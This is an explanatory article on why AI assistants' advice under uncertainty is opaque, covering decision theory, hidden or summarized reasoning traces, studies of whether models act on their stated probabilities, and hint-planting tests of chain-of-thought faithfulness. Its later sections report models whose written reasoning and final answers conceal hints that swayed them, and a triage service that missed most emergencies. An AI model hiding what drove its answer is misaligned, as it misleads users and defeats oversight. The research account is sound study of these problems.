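# Opaque AI assistants, transparency and trust in decisions under uncertainty

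## What makes advice from an AI assistant opaque

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational system built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text. People ask these systems about money, health and work, and often the right answer depends on facts that nobody has yet. Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, note that people increasingly take important decisions to AI as well as to human experts. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, cite a tracking poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose LLM tool for health information or advice in the past year.

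A person who asks an AI assistant for advice sees a recommendation and some supporting prose. The advice is opaque if the user cannot find out what produced the recommendation. Transparency is access to information about how a recommendation came about, or about how reliable its source is. A person can have one kind of information without the other. For example, a patient may know how often a blood test gives a wrong result but nothing about its chemistry.

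### A decision under uncertainty

A decision under uncertainty is a choice among options whose results depend on facts not yet known. Suppose a person with $20,000 can invest $8,000 of it in a friend's venture. The venture has a 60% chance of doubling the investment, leaving the person with $28,000, and a 40% chance of losing it, leaving $12,000. A real venture has many possible results, and the investor has no reliable probabilities for them.

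One way to advise this person is to average the money:

0.6 × $28,000 + 0.4 × $12,000 = $21,600

That is more than $20,000, so a risk-neutral adviser, who counts every dollar alike, says yes.

Many people do not count every dollar alike. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person deciding, including their attitude to risk, and the expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A standard way to represent caution is to let utility be the natural logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount and a dollar counts for more when the person has fewer of them. With wealth in thousands of dollars, the two options score:

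- invest: 0.6 ln 28 + 0.4 ln 12 = 2.993
- keep the money: ln 20 = 2.996

The cautious adviser narrowly recommends against the gamble. A win would add 0.336 to the investor's utility and a loss would subtract 0.511. Weighted by their probabilities, the loss slightly outweighs the gain (0.204 against 0.202). The gamble is worth about as much to this investor as $19,951 in hand. The adviser would recommend taking it if the chance of success were just a little above 60%.

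The two advisers agree on every fact and give opposite advice. A bare "yes" or "no" doesn't show which attitude to risk lies behind it, or how the advice depends on the person's savings and the options considered. If the person had $200,000 in savings, the same logarithmic rule would favor the same $8,000 stake, because the possible loss would be a small part of the total. And if the venture accepts smaller sums, the cautious adviser would approve a stake of $4,000, which scores 3.016. The person left out this better option by asking only about staking all $8,000 or nothing. Eigner and Händler follow an older account of decision-making by Herbert Simon, with phases for gathering information, setting out the options and choosing among them, and they describe uses for an LLM in each. An assumption can therefore enter the advice well before any recommendation is made.

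### How a language model produces an answer

The design of a language model does not require it to do either of these sums. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) explains that a model predicts tokens, which are words, characters or other short strings. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Large models had hundreds of billions of parameters by 2023.

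Developers then adapt the trained model by fine-tuning or prompting. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters using further data, often data on which answers people prefer. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged and adds instructions or examples to the model's input. One company may train the model, another may fine-tune it for financial questions, and the user's own wording adapts it further.

Software often picks a token partly by chance. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 55% and "No" a probability of 45% after the question about the venture, two people who type exactly the same question could receive opposite advice. The 55% is the probability of a word at that point in the text, but it is easy to mistake for the venture's chance of success. Many current models write a reasoning trace before the answer, which may include a calculation like the ones above. The user generally cannot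 tell whether it does, or whether the answer depends on that calculation.

### Four sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three forms of opacity in algorithms: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy (the gap between people who write code and people who do not), and the opacity that machine learning produces at scale. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which adapts her scheme to AI governance, she argued that people need to distinguish the forms to match each with a remedy. Burrell was writing about systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters. Language models show all three forms and make each worse in some respect. Companies also give users a summary of a language model's reasoning instead of the full text, which is a source of opacity that a spam filter could not have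 because it writes no reasoning.

Secrecy is the source of opacity that a company could choose to remove. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of disclosure about their models. The average was just under 41, down from 58 the year before. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the team had changed many indicators and added new companies, but most of the developers it had scored before also lost points. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose assistants the public uses most, were in a middle group with an average of 36. Training data and training compute (the amount of calculation that went into the model) were among the least disclosed topics. Outsiders therefore have little evidence about whether an assistant's training pushed it toward cautious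 financial advice. Liao and Vaughan describe another problem, particular to these services. Providers update their models, often without publishing the details, so the advice may change from one month to the next with no visible reason.

Disclosure alone would not help most users, because they lack the expertise to use it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, stress that opacity depends on the user as well as the system, so a program that an engineer can follow may be a black box to everyone else. People who look up health information often cannot check the medical content either, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the practical decision for them may be whether to bring a given question to an LLM at all. Unlike a credit score, a fluent paragraph also invites the reader to picture a humanlike adviser, and Liao and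 Vaughan report that people already held mistaken ideas of how LLMs work.

Experts face a different limit, the size of the computation. Even if a company published every parameter of its model, a reader would have hundreds of billions of unlabeled numbers to interpret. Wood and Rebera call a system opaque in practice when a competent person could follow any part of it but could never get through the whole, and they point out that developers may replace a model before anyone finishes reviewing it. They call a system opaque in principle when no one is in a position to understand it, and they consider LLMs opaque in both senses. The second sense is broad, since it includes cases where the relevant mathematics is merely not known yet, and research could make those cases fewer. It still fits LLMs for now, because training set their parameters and no one can fully say which encode a rule someone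 intended and which encode a statistical pattern in the data.

The model may also be only one part of the assistant, which can combine several models with a search engine, outside tools, and filters on inputs and outputs. A change to any of these can change the advice. Someone investigating a bad recommendation about the venture would have to find out whether the fault lay in the model, in a web page the search engine retrieved, or in a filter that removed a warning.

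Some AI companies give developers summaries of a model's reasoning trace instead of the original text. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, the reasoning text that developers receive is always a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. On Anthropic's newer models, even the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI tells developers that its interface does not return the reasoning text, which may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written about the older o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI gave safety as its reason for exposing reasoning only in summarized form; Anthropic's guide mentions preventing misuse. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes its "thought summaries" as summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts.

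Summarizing a model's reasoning is also a form of secrecy that a company chooses, but it is harder for the user to notice. When a company declines to describe its training data, the user can see that something is missing, whereas a summary fills the gap with readable text. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but users cannot check this without the original. If the full trace for the venture question weighed the $12,000 outcome at length and the summary left this out, the user would see a tidy argument for investing and have no reason to suspect an omission. Even the raw trace might not show why the model gave its advice, because experiments have found that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer.

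### Good decisions and good outcomes

A user who cannot inspect the advice can learn very little about its quality from one outcome. Suppose the 60% figure is correct, the person does not mind risk and the assistant recommends investing. The person still has a 40% chance of losing the money, even though investing was a good decision given what anyone knew that day. Conversely, a person who could not afford to lose $8,000 but invested it on a careless "yes" may double the money.

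One outcome is weak evidence of whether an assistant's stated probability is right. Suppose the assistant says that ventures of this kind succeed 60% of the time, and the user thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 60% or 40%. A success is 1.5 times as probable under the first figure as under the second, so after one success the user should move from even odds to 60:40 in the assistant's favor. After fifty independent ventures with thirty successes, the odds would be about 58 to 1. Most people make only a few large decisions of any one kind, so a record that long has to come from many users or from deliberate testing.

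Even a long track record can show only whether the assistant's probabilities were right, not whether it applied the right attitude to risk. The right attitude depends on what the person wants, which can't be learned from counting successful ventures.

### Trust, reliance and justified trust

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on an adviser, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the advice, and researchers measure it by what people choose. The distinction comes from work on older kinds of automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed studies that defined trust as a belief or attitude, an intention, or a behavior. It defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance without fully determining it, since a person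 may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but be too busy to do the job by hand.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefits the controllers could have provided. With advice, over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. For a gamble like the venture, advice should count as wrong only if it was wrong when the assistant gave it, because otherwise every investor who followed advice and was unlucky would count as over-reliant.

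In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) propose a causal test for whether trust in a system is warranted. The system's trustworthiness must cause the trust, so that making the system worse would, at least in theory, lower the trust. Trust that comes from an attractive interface fails the test because it would remain even if the system became much less accurate. In their account, trust arises only when the user has something at stake, and it must be trust to do something in particular, which they call a contract. For example, a person may reasonably trust an assistant to explain what a stock option is but have no grounds to trust its estimate that a venture will succeed. Justified trust, a closely related idea, is based on good evidence that the adviser is reliable for the task at hand.

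Such evidence can come from an adviser's reasoning or from its track record, and Jacovi and colleagues illustrate both with a doctor. Patients may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies for a claim, because the reasoning looks like good reasoning. They may also trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses, even if they have never heard the doctor's reasoning. Opacity makes it hard to judge an assistant's reasoning. Ignorance of the subject does too, since a layperson who doesn't know what sound reasoning about the task looks like gains nothing from watching even a simple, fully visible procedure. People can still use an opaque system's track record as evidence if somebody has tested the system and published the results.

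### Three readings of one claim

Wood and Rebera list lower trust among the effects opacity can have on users, and the claim that opacity erodes trust is common. This claim can mean that people say they trust an opaque assistant less, that they rely on it less, or that they ought to rely on it less.

Researchers can use a questionnaire to test whether people say they trust an opaque assistant less, but to learn whether people rely on it less, they have to record what people choose when they have its advice. Stated trust and reliance can differ. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed more trust in human experts than in AI but relied more on the AI, partly because social barriers kept them from going to the experts. Such interviews show that this difference can occur, but not how common it is. Lee and See also give a reason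 to doubt that opacity necessarily lowers trust. In their account, trust matters most when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely, because people then need something other than understanding to guide them.

Whether people should rely less on an opaque assistant depends on the evidence about its reliability, and surveys of users cannot settle the question. The answer may also depend on why the assistant is opaque. A computation too large to follow need not count against an assistant that has done well on many tests resembling the user's problem. Secrecy about the tests is more damaging because it removes evidence that could have made up for not seeing how the assistant works.

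## How an assistant reaches a recommendation under uncertainty

A recommendation under uncertainty depends on a belief about the facts, a preference over the outcomes, and a rule that combines them. The belief is a probability, and the preference is a utility for each possible outcome or, equivalently, a loss for each kind of mistake. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. A language model need not contain any of these parts, but researchers can test whether it behaves as if it did. If it does, a user who gets bad advice can ask which part was wrong.

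### Belief, preference and rule

For a choice between acting and holding back, all three parts fit in one formula. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the example of a student who may drop out of college. Extra support that turns out to be unnecessary costs 100. Failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. If p is the probability that the student drops out, the expected costs are:

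- offer support: (1 − p) × 100
- do nothing: p × 1,000

The two are equal when p = 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9%, so the college should offer support if the probability is higher than that. The cutoff is always the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. The same formula puts the cautious investor's cutoff in the venture example just above 60%.

An assistant that put the student's risk at 20% but treated the two mistakes as equally bad would advise against support, because its cutoff would be 50%. A user could therefore mistake its wrong preference for ignorance of the facts.

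Emergency triage may be a real case of this. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, on written descriptions of patients and found that it failed to send more than half of the emergencies to an emergency department. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used the same cases and asked several models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service, for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. Every model gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time. Yet the service had caught only 48% of the emergencies, while sending about 10% of the other patients unnecessarily. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly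 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

Preference explains much of the failure, but probably not all of it. A change of preference alone would normally send more healthy patients to the hospital too, because it lowers the cutoff. An improvement without that increase suggests that the service's choices also failed to follow its model's probabilities consistently. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that, even for the same rate of false alarms, the service caught fewer emergencies than the probabilities would have allowed. They could not examine the service directly, because the tested version is no longer available and its instructions and safeguards were never public.

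### Whether the stated probability guides the choice

The triage study relied on elicited beliefs, the probabilities a model gives when asked. These probabilities might have no connection to the model's choices. To test for a connection, researchers ask for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another, so that the model cannot adjust one answer to fit the other.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The study sampled 200 cases for each task and repeated each case five times. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

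Their main test works without knowing the model's preferences. It compares patients to whom the model gives the same chance of heart disease, such as 30%. If that probability captures all the information about the disease that the model uses in its choices, the patients it diagnoses as ill should have the disease no more often than the ones it clears. A preference can move the cutoff for diagnosis up or down, but it cannot separate sick from healthy patients who have the same stated probability. If the diagnosed patients are ill more often, the model used information that the stated probability left out.

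All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure by how much, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis first from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. For Llama, adding the decision reduced the prediction error by 15% on average. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the reduction was only 5% to 6%, and the margin of error included zero for DeepSeek-R1 and the minimal setting of GPT-5. The stated probability therefore omitted some information in every case, but not much in the stronger models.

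The researchers also checked whether choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose, and found that they clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six more were compatible with a weaker version of this condition, and Llama violated it on the fever task. Passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the belief it reports, since a sophisticated enough model could misreport its belief and still pass.

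A model's probability can guide its choices and still be inconsistent with its other probabilities. For example, the chance that a patient has diabetes should equal the average of the chances for patients who exercise and patients who don't, weighted by how common each group is. The models were typically much less consistent on such checks than a simple statistical predictor, and models whose choices fitted their beliefs well were not necessarily more consistent.

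Another approach is to ask how much of a model's behavior one belief can explain. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to decide whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. Each case came with 16 questions, of which three asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision. The researchers used some of the answers to infer a single number between 0 and 1 for each case, then used that number to predict the other answers.

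For highly capable models, the inferred number ordered the remaining answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. When the best models were simply asked once for a probability, their answer had over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all their other answers. Weak models acted less coherently, and their stated probabilities were poorer summaries of the coherence they had.

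A model's belief can depend on the reasoning it happens to write. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A person who asks the same question in a new chat may therefore get advice based on a different belief.

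### Which preferences the model acts on

Researchers can infer a model's preference from its probabilities and choices. A model that sends patients to the hospital whenever its probability of an emergency exceeds 10% behaves as if missing an emergency were nine times as bad as an unnecessary trip, because the two risks balance at a probability of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this method to the same four medical tasks and the same models as the belief study. They estimated how heavily each model weighed a false alarm, a missed diagnosis and a deferral, and also asked the models which weights they would use. When combined with the stated probabilities, the reported weights implied choices that matched 24% to 60% of the models' actual decisions, compared with 61% to 82% for the estimated weights.

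The comparison favors the inferred weights because the researchers had fitted them to the same decisions used in the comparison. For Llama, their advantage was less than one percentage point, but for GPT-5 at its minimal setting, they scored 82% against 28% at best, a gap too large for fitting to explain. The models' reports tended to overstate how much a missed diagnosis counted in their choices.

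A model's default preference also varies from product to product. In the triage study, the default weighting of missed emergencies ranged from moderate to strong, depending on the model and how much reasoning the researchers allowed. Gambling experiments on older models show the same variety in attitudes to risk. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed five models and 120 people ten boxes, some red and some blue, one of which hid a coin. Each player chose a color and a stake. All the models nearly always picked the more common color, so they agreed on which color was more likely to hide the coin. But o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever the odds, while Gemini 1.5 Pro usually staked under 30%.

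A risk-neutral player would stake as much as possible whenever the odds were better than even. If wins and losses are equal in size, a player following the cautious logarithmic rule would stake 20% when six boxes in ten have the right color and 80% when nine do. People behaved more like the cautious player, staking about 25% at the poorest odds and much more as the odds improved.

If the default preference is unknown, a user can state the right one, though this does not always work. In the triage study, GPT-5.4 followed the stated costs closely even with minimal reasoning, while GPT-5-mini hardly responded unless it could reason first. Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction at every setting but not far enough, especially when the stated costs were extreme. In the diagnosis tasks, the inferred weights usually moved toward the stated ones too, but GPT-5's moved the wrong way in 12.5% of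 the settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. Those tasks allowed a third option, deferral, whose cost the models could also misjudge.

Changing a model's beliefs can also change its preferences. When Yamin and colleagues added the true probability of disease to the diagnosis prompt, they expected to correct the models' beliefs without affecting their preferences. But the models deferred much less often, as if they had become more averse to deferring. Their choices became more consistent, with one set of weights now matching 90% to 99% of them, though the weights were different from before.

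### Whether the rule is sound, and why the studies differ

The most favorable result about the rule comes from a study of coding work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine contracts in sequence. Each paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. The researchers chose tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. Before each contract, the model estimated its probability of success and accepted or declined. After each contract it accepted, it learned the result.

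A rational contractor accepts whenever the probability of success is above some cutoff, which may depend on how much money it has made so far. For each level of profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cutoffs correctly classified nearly all decisions by every model. They also yield a utility function, because accepting a contract at the cutoff leaves expected utility unchanged. For example, if a model with no profit yet accepts above 60%, and gaining a dollar has a utility of 1, then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (utility of losing a dollar) = 0, so losing a dollar has a utility of −1.5. By this method, every model was risk-averse. The instructions may have contributed, since they told the models to decline contracts they were not confident about.

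In this experiment, the models used a sound decision rule but still made poor decisions because they were too optimistic. They kept predicting success more than half the time even after repeated failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts and its profits rose, whereas GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned roughly nothing.

All models were "approximately rational" here, but all models failed the test in the diagnosis study. The tests differ greatly in strictness. In the coding study, the model wrote its probability just before its decision in the same reply, which makes agreement easier. The researchers also fitted the cutoff, so a model could pass with any stable cutoff, even a foolish one. The diagnosis study used separate conversations and counted even a small amount of leftover information in the choice as a failure. Smolin and Wilder asked only how well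 one belief predicts behavior, and a model can do very well on that measure without being perfectly consistent.

An assistant's choice can contradict the probability it gives in the same reply. In the October 2026 paper that supplied the dropout example, Yamin and colleagues tested six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and specified in every prompt how heavily each kind of mistake counted. Those weights set the probability at which the right choice changes, so only one choice is right for any given probability. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they gave.

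The results also vary with the model and the task. Smolin and Wilder found that coherence rose with general capability, and in the diagnosis study the weakest model, Llama, had the largest gap. The models' decisions added 16% to the accuracy of predictions about heart disease but only 2% for fever. The studies are not fully independent, because Bryan Wilder of Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote five of them and two share their tasks and models. Together, they suggest that a strong model's stated probability is a good but incomplete guide to its choices, while a small model's is a poor guide.

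### Same facts, different advice

Advice should change when the facts or the person's preferences change, but not when someone words the same facts differently. A 60% chance that a treatment will work is a 40% chance that it won't, and psychologists have known for decades that people often respond differently to the two descriptions.

Language models can change their recommendation when the same odds are given as a chance of failure instead of a chance of success. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on both wordings, using 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, each with four different probabilities of a good outcome. The models could recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and the recommendation changed in 32% of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini changed most often, at 63%, and Qwen3-VL least, at 22%. GPT-5 changed in 33%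 of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23%.

Few of these changes were reversals between "yes" and "no", which happened in only 0.6% of pairs. Most often, a model was uncertain when told the chance of success and advised against the action when told the chance of failure. That difference can still matter to someone deciding on a treatment, since "it's unclear" and "don't" may lead to different choices. Random variation does not explain the effect. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational wording, repeating the same prompt changed the recommendation 7% of the time, while switching between the success and failure descriptions changed it 34% of the time.

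The wording of a question is a poor substitute for asking about someone's attitude to risk, particularly if the person has only copied a figure from a leaflet. The models' more cautious advice could still be defended on the grounds that a person who mentions failure is probably more worried about it. The scenarios leave room for this reading because they did not specify what the person wanted.

When the researchers stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure, changes in the model's advice fell from 34% to 7%, about the same as for identical prompts. Telling the model to work out the other probability and ignore the framing helped less, reducing changes to 23%. Stating both figures made the advice more consistent, but the study did not test whether it made the advice better.

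Smolin and Wilder found that framing had little effect on GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined in detail. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they framed the choice as a probability cutoff, a pair of penalties for the two kinds of error, or a bet, all of which implied the same decision. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the choice was a bet. The two studies can both be right, because Smolin and Wilder used a newer model and always stated the payoffs in these comparisons, whereas Zhang and colleagues left the preferences open, which gave the wording more influence.

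Models are also inconsistent when they judge what somebody else wants, which an assistant has to do to recommend a flight or an apartment. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of a traveler's or tenant's preferences and asked about money in two ways. Suppose a model estimates that the traveler would pay at most $400 for flight A and $450 for flight B, and the tickets cost $300 and $320. Flight A is then worth $100 more than its price and flight B $130 more, so B is the better deal by $30. If the model is consistent, then when asked directly how much B's price would have to change to make the two equally attractive, it should answer that the price would have to rise by $30.

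The two methods gave detectably different answers in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, even after the researchers averaged 15 responses to each question. They clearly favored different offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons. Qwen 3.6 27B had the lowest rate of detectable disagreement, 42%, but this is not a sign of good judgment, since it also had the largest errors on hotels, and disagreement is harder to detect when answers vary a lot. With GPT-5.5, the two methods gave detectably different answers in 83% of comparisons, but the preferred offer clearly switched in only one of 48.

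The study had no human participants, so it cannot show which method came closer to what a real traveler wants. People are also inconsistent about what they would pay, and the models may be no worse. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that an assistant works out one stable set of preferences for its user and applies it throughout.

### Training models to be coherent

Small models often contradict their own stated beliefs, so Yamin and colleagues tried to train them to be consistent. They turned 20 public datasets, on subjects from loans to equipment failure, into short written cases. They first asked each model for a probability based only on the evidence. Then they added the costs of the two possible mistakes, which they varied and described in eight ways, for example as an insurance decision or as a bet. They trained each model to give its own earlier probability and then make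 the choice it implied given the costs. The models learned to act on their beliefs, but nothing in the training made those beliefs more accurate.

When models answered directly before training, mentioning costs shifted their stated probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than chance variation would. This is a mistake, because the cost of extra support has no bearing on whether a student will drop out. Training reduced the shift to 2 to 12 points. It also made every model's choices fit its stated probabilities better, and this improvement carried over almost fully to subjects not seen in training.

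The benefit of training carried over less well to new ways of describing the costs. When training left out a whole type of description, such as every version involving a bet or a trade, models that answered directly still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases of that type. Models that also learned to write out the calculation did best on familiar descriptions, where three of them erred less than 2% of the time. But on unfamiliar descriptions, three of the six did worse than they had before training, when they were simply asked to reason step by step. They seem to have learned to recognize certain kinds of problem better than they learned the general rule.

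The most useful result for advice may be that most of the models tested could be trained to notice missing information. The researchers sometimes replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail, such as how long the intervention takes. No cutoff exists without both costs, so the right response is to point out the gap. Untrained models that answered directly correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six did so at least 93% of the time. The training also made them worse at the decision itself, so the researchers had one trained model check for missing costs and pass complete cases to another. That combination gave the correct overall response in 88% to 99% of cases for five of the six model families and sizes. Nobody has yet shown that the same training would help the much larger models behind popular assistants,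 which start out more coherent.

### What a user can recover by asking

The belief is the easiest of the three hidden parts to recover. A user can open a new conversation, give the facts without the stakes or the options, and ask for a probability. Asking several times and averaging the answers reduces the influence of any one line of reasoning. With a strong model, the result is a reasonable summary of the belief behind its advice.

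Asking an assistant how it weighs the possible mistakes is not very reliable, because the weights models report match their choices poorly. Users do better to state their own weights, along with the chances of both success and failure if they know them. They can also find the assistant's cutoff by varying the probability in the question until the advice switches, although including a probability may itself change how the model weighs the outcomes.

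Anyone with a probability and two costs can check the rule by hand. Suppose an assistant advises against a $200 inspection of a used car, but in a separate conversation puts the chance of a serious fault at 15%. An unnecessary inspection would waste $200, and buying a faulty car without one would cost the user $3,000 more than inspecting it. The rule favors inspection when the chance of a fault is above 200 / 3,200, or about 6%, so for a buyer with these costs the advice contradicts the assistant's own estimate. The user can state the two costs and ask again. If the advice changes, the assistant had probably been weighing the costs differently. If it stays the same, the assistant has either ignored the stated costs or misapplied the rule. The user cannot find out whether 15% is right by questioning the assistant further, and would have to check it against repair records for that model.

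## Whether the reasoning an assistant shows is the reasoning it used

People can check an assistant's advice by reading its displayed reasoning only if that reasoning is a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what determined the answer. This seems like a more direct check than comparing the assistant's answers across conversations.

### Traces, summaries and later explanations

An assistant can show its raw reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, or a post-hoc explanation, which is a justification it writes after choosing the answer. For the $8,000 venture, the raw trace might run to several pages and include a false start, and the summary might be two sentences about expected returns. If the user then asks "Why did you say yes?", the reply is a post-hoc explanation.

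As noted earlier, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI provide summaries instead of the raw trace. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide for developers who use Claude through Amazon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary. Code examples from Vercel, a company that resells access to many models, show OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returning summaries. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers an exception, the company's gpt-oss models, which provide the raw trace because anyone can download and run them. These documents describe what developers receive, and the company behind a chat app decides how much of that its users see.

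Anyone can ask a model to explain an answer afterwards, but the model may no longer have access to the reasoning it would need to report. OpenAI instructs developers using gpt-oss to delete the earlier reasoning from the conversation once the model has given its final answer. If a user then asks why the model gave that answer, it has only the rest of the conversation to go on, as an outside reader would. Developers using Claude can pass its earlier reasoning back to it in encrypted form, but Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer.

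### Planting a hint

Researchers have no independent record of a model's reasoning to compare with the reasoning it writes out, so they introduce a known influence and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

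To see how Young's version of the test works, suppose a multiple-choice question asks which of four drugs most likely caused a patient's low potassium. The right answer is B, a diuretic that lowers potassium.

1. The model answers the question with no hint and chooses B.
2. The researcher picks a wrong option at random, say D, a diuretic that raises potassium. The model gets the same question again with an added line stating that a Stanford professor, an expert in the subject, believes the answer is D.
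3. If the model now chooses D, the hint counts as having influenced it. If it chooses anything else, the researcher sets the case aside.
4. A judge, which is another language model, reads the trace and decides whether the conclusion depends on the hint.

The assistant might write in its trace that diuretics make patients lose potassium, that D is a diuretic, and that D is therefore the culprit, without mentioning the professor. This trace would count as unfaithful, but a layperson who doesn't know that this diuretic is an exception would find the argument convincing. If the assistant had instead written that it was deferring to the professor, the trace would count as faithful, though the answer would be just as wrong. A faithful trace helps the user because it shows the bad reason behind the answer.

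Young ran this test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and five kinds of written hint. The models switched to the suggested answer in more than 10,000 runs, about a third of the total. The judge found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

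Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* had reported much lower rates from a similar test, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and he attributes the gap to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more lenient judge. Comparing rates from different studies therefore cannot show whether models are becoming more faithful. Comparing models within one study is safer, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned the planted cues significantly more often than models without that training.

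The verdict also depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's alternative method first searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as faithful. For the professor hint, it rated 97.3% of traces as faithful, while the judge rated only 53.9% that way. Evidently a trace can mention the professor and still present its conclusion as independently reasoned. Some of the switches may also have happened by chance, because Young ran each prompt only once, although he chose settings that keep random variation low. In those cases there was no influence to report, so the true faithfulness rates may be a little higher.

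Traces were least reliable about social pressure. When the hint was that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, the judge found an acknowledgment in only 35.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. People who ask for advice often mention what somebody else thinks, for example that a brother-in-law in finance likes the venture, and this may sway the assistant without appearing in its reasoning. The user can test for this by asking several times with the remark and several times without it.

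Most users see only the final answer, where models acknowledge the hint much less often than in their reasoning traces. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the traces in Young's study mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. It may also be missing because the models were prompted to select one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons. Either way, a user who reads only the answer would usually not learn that the hint had influenced it.

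### Altering the reasoning

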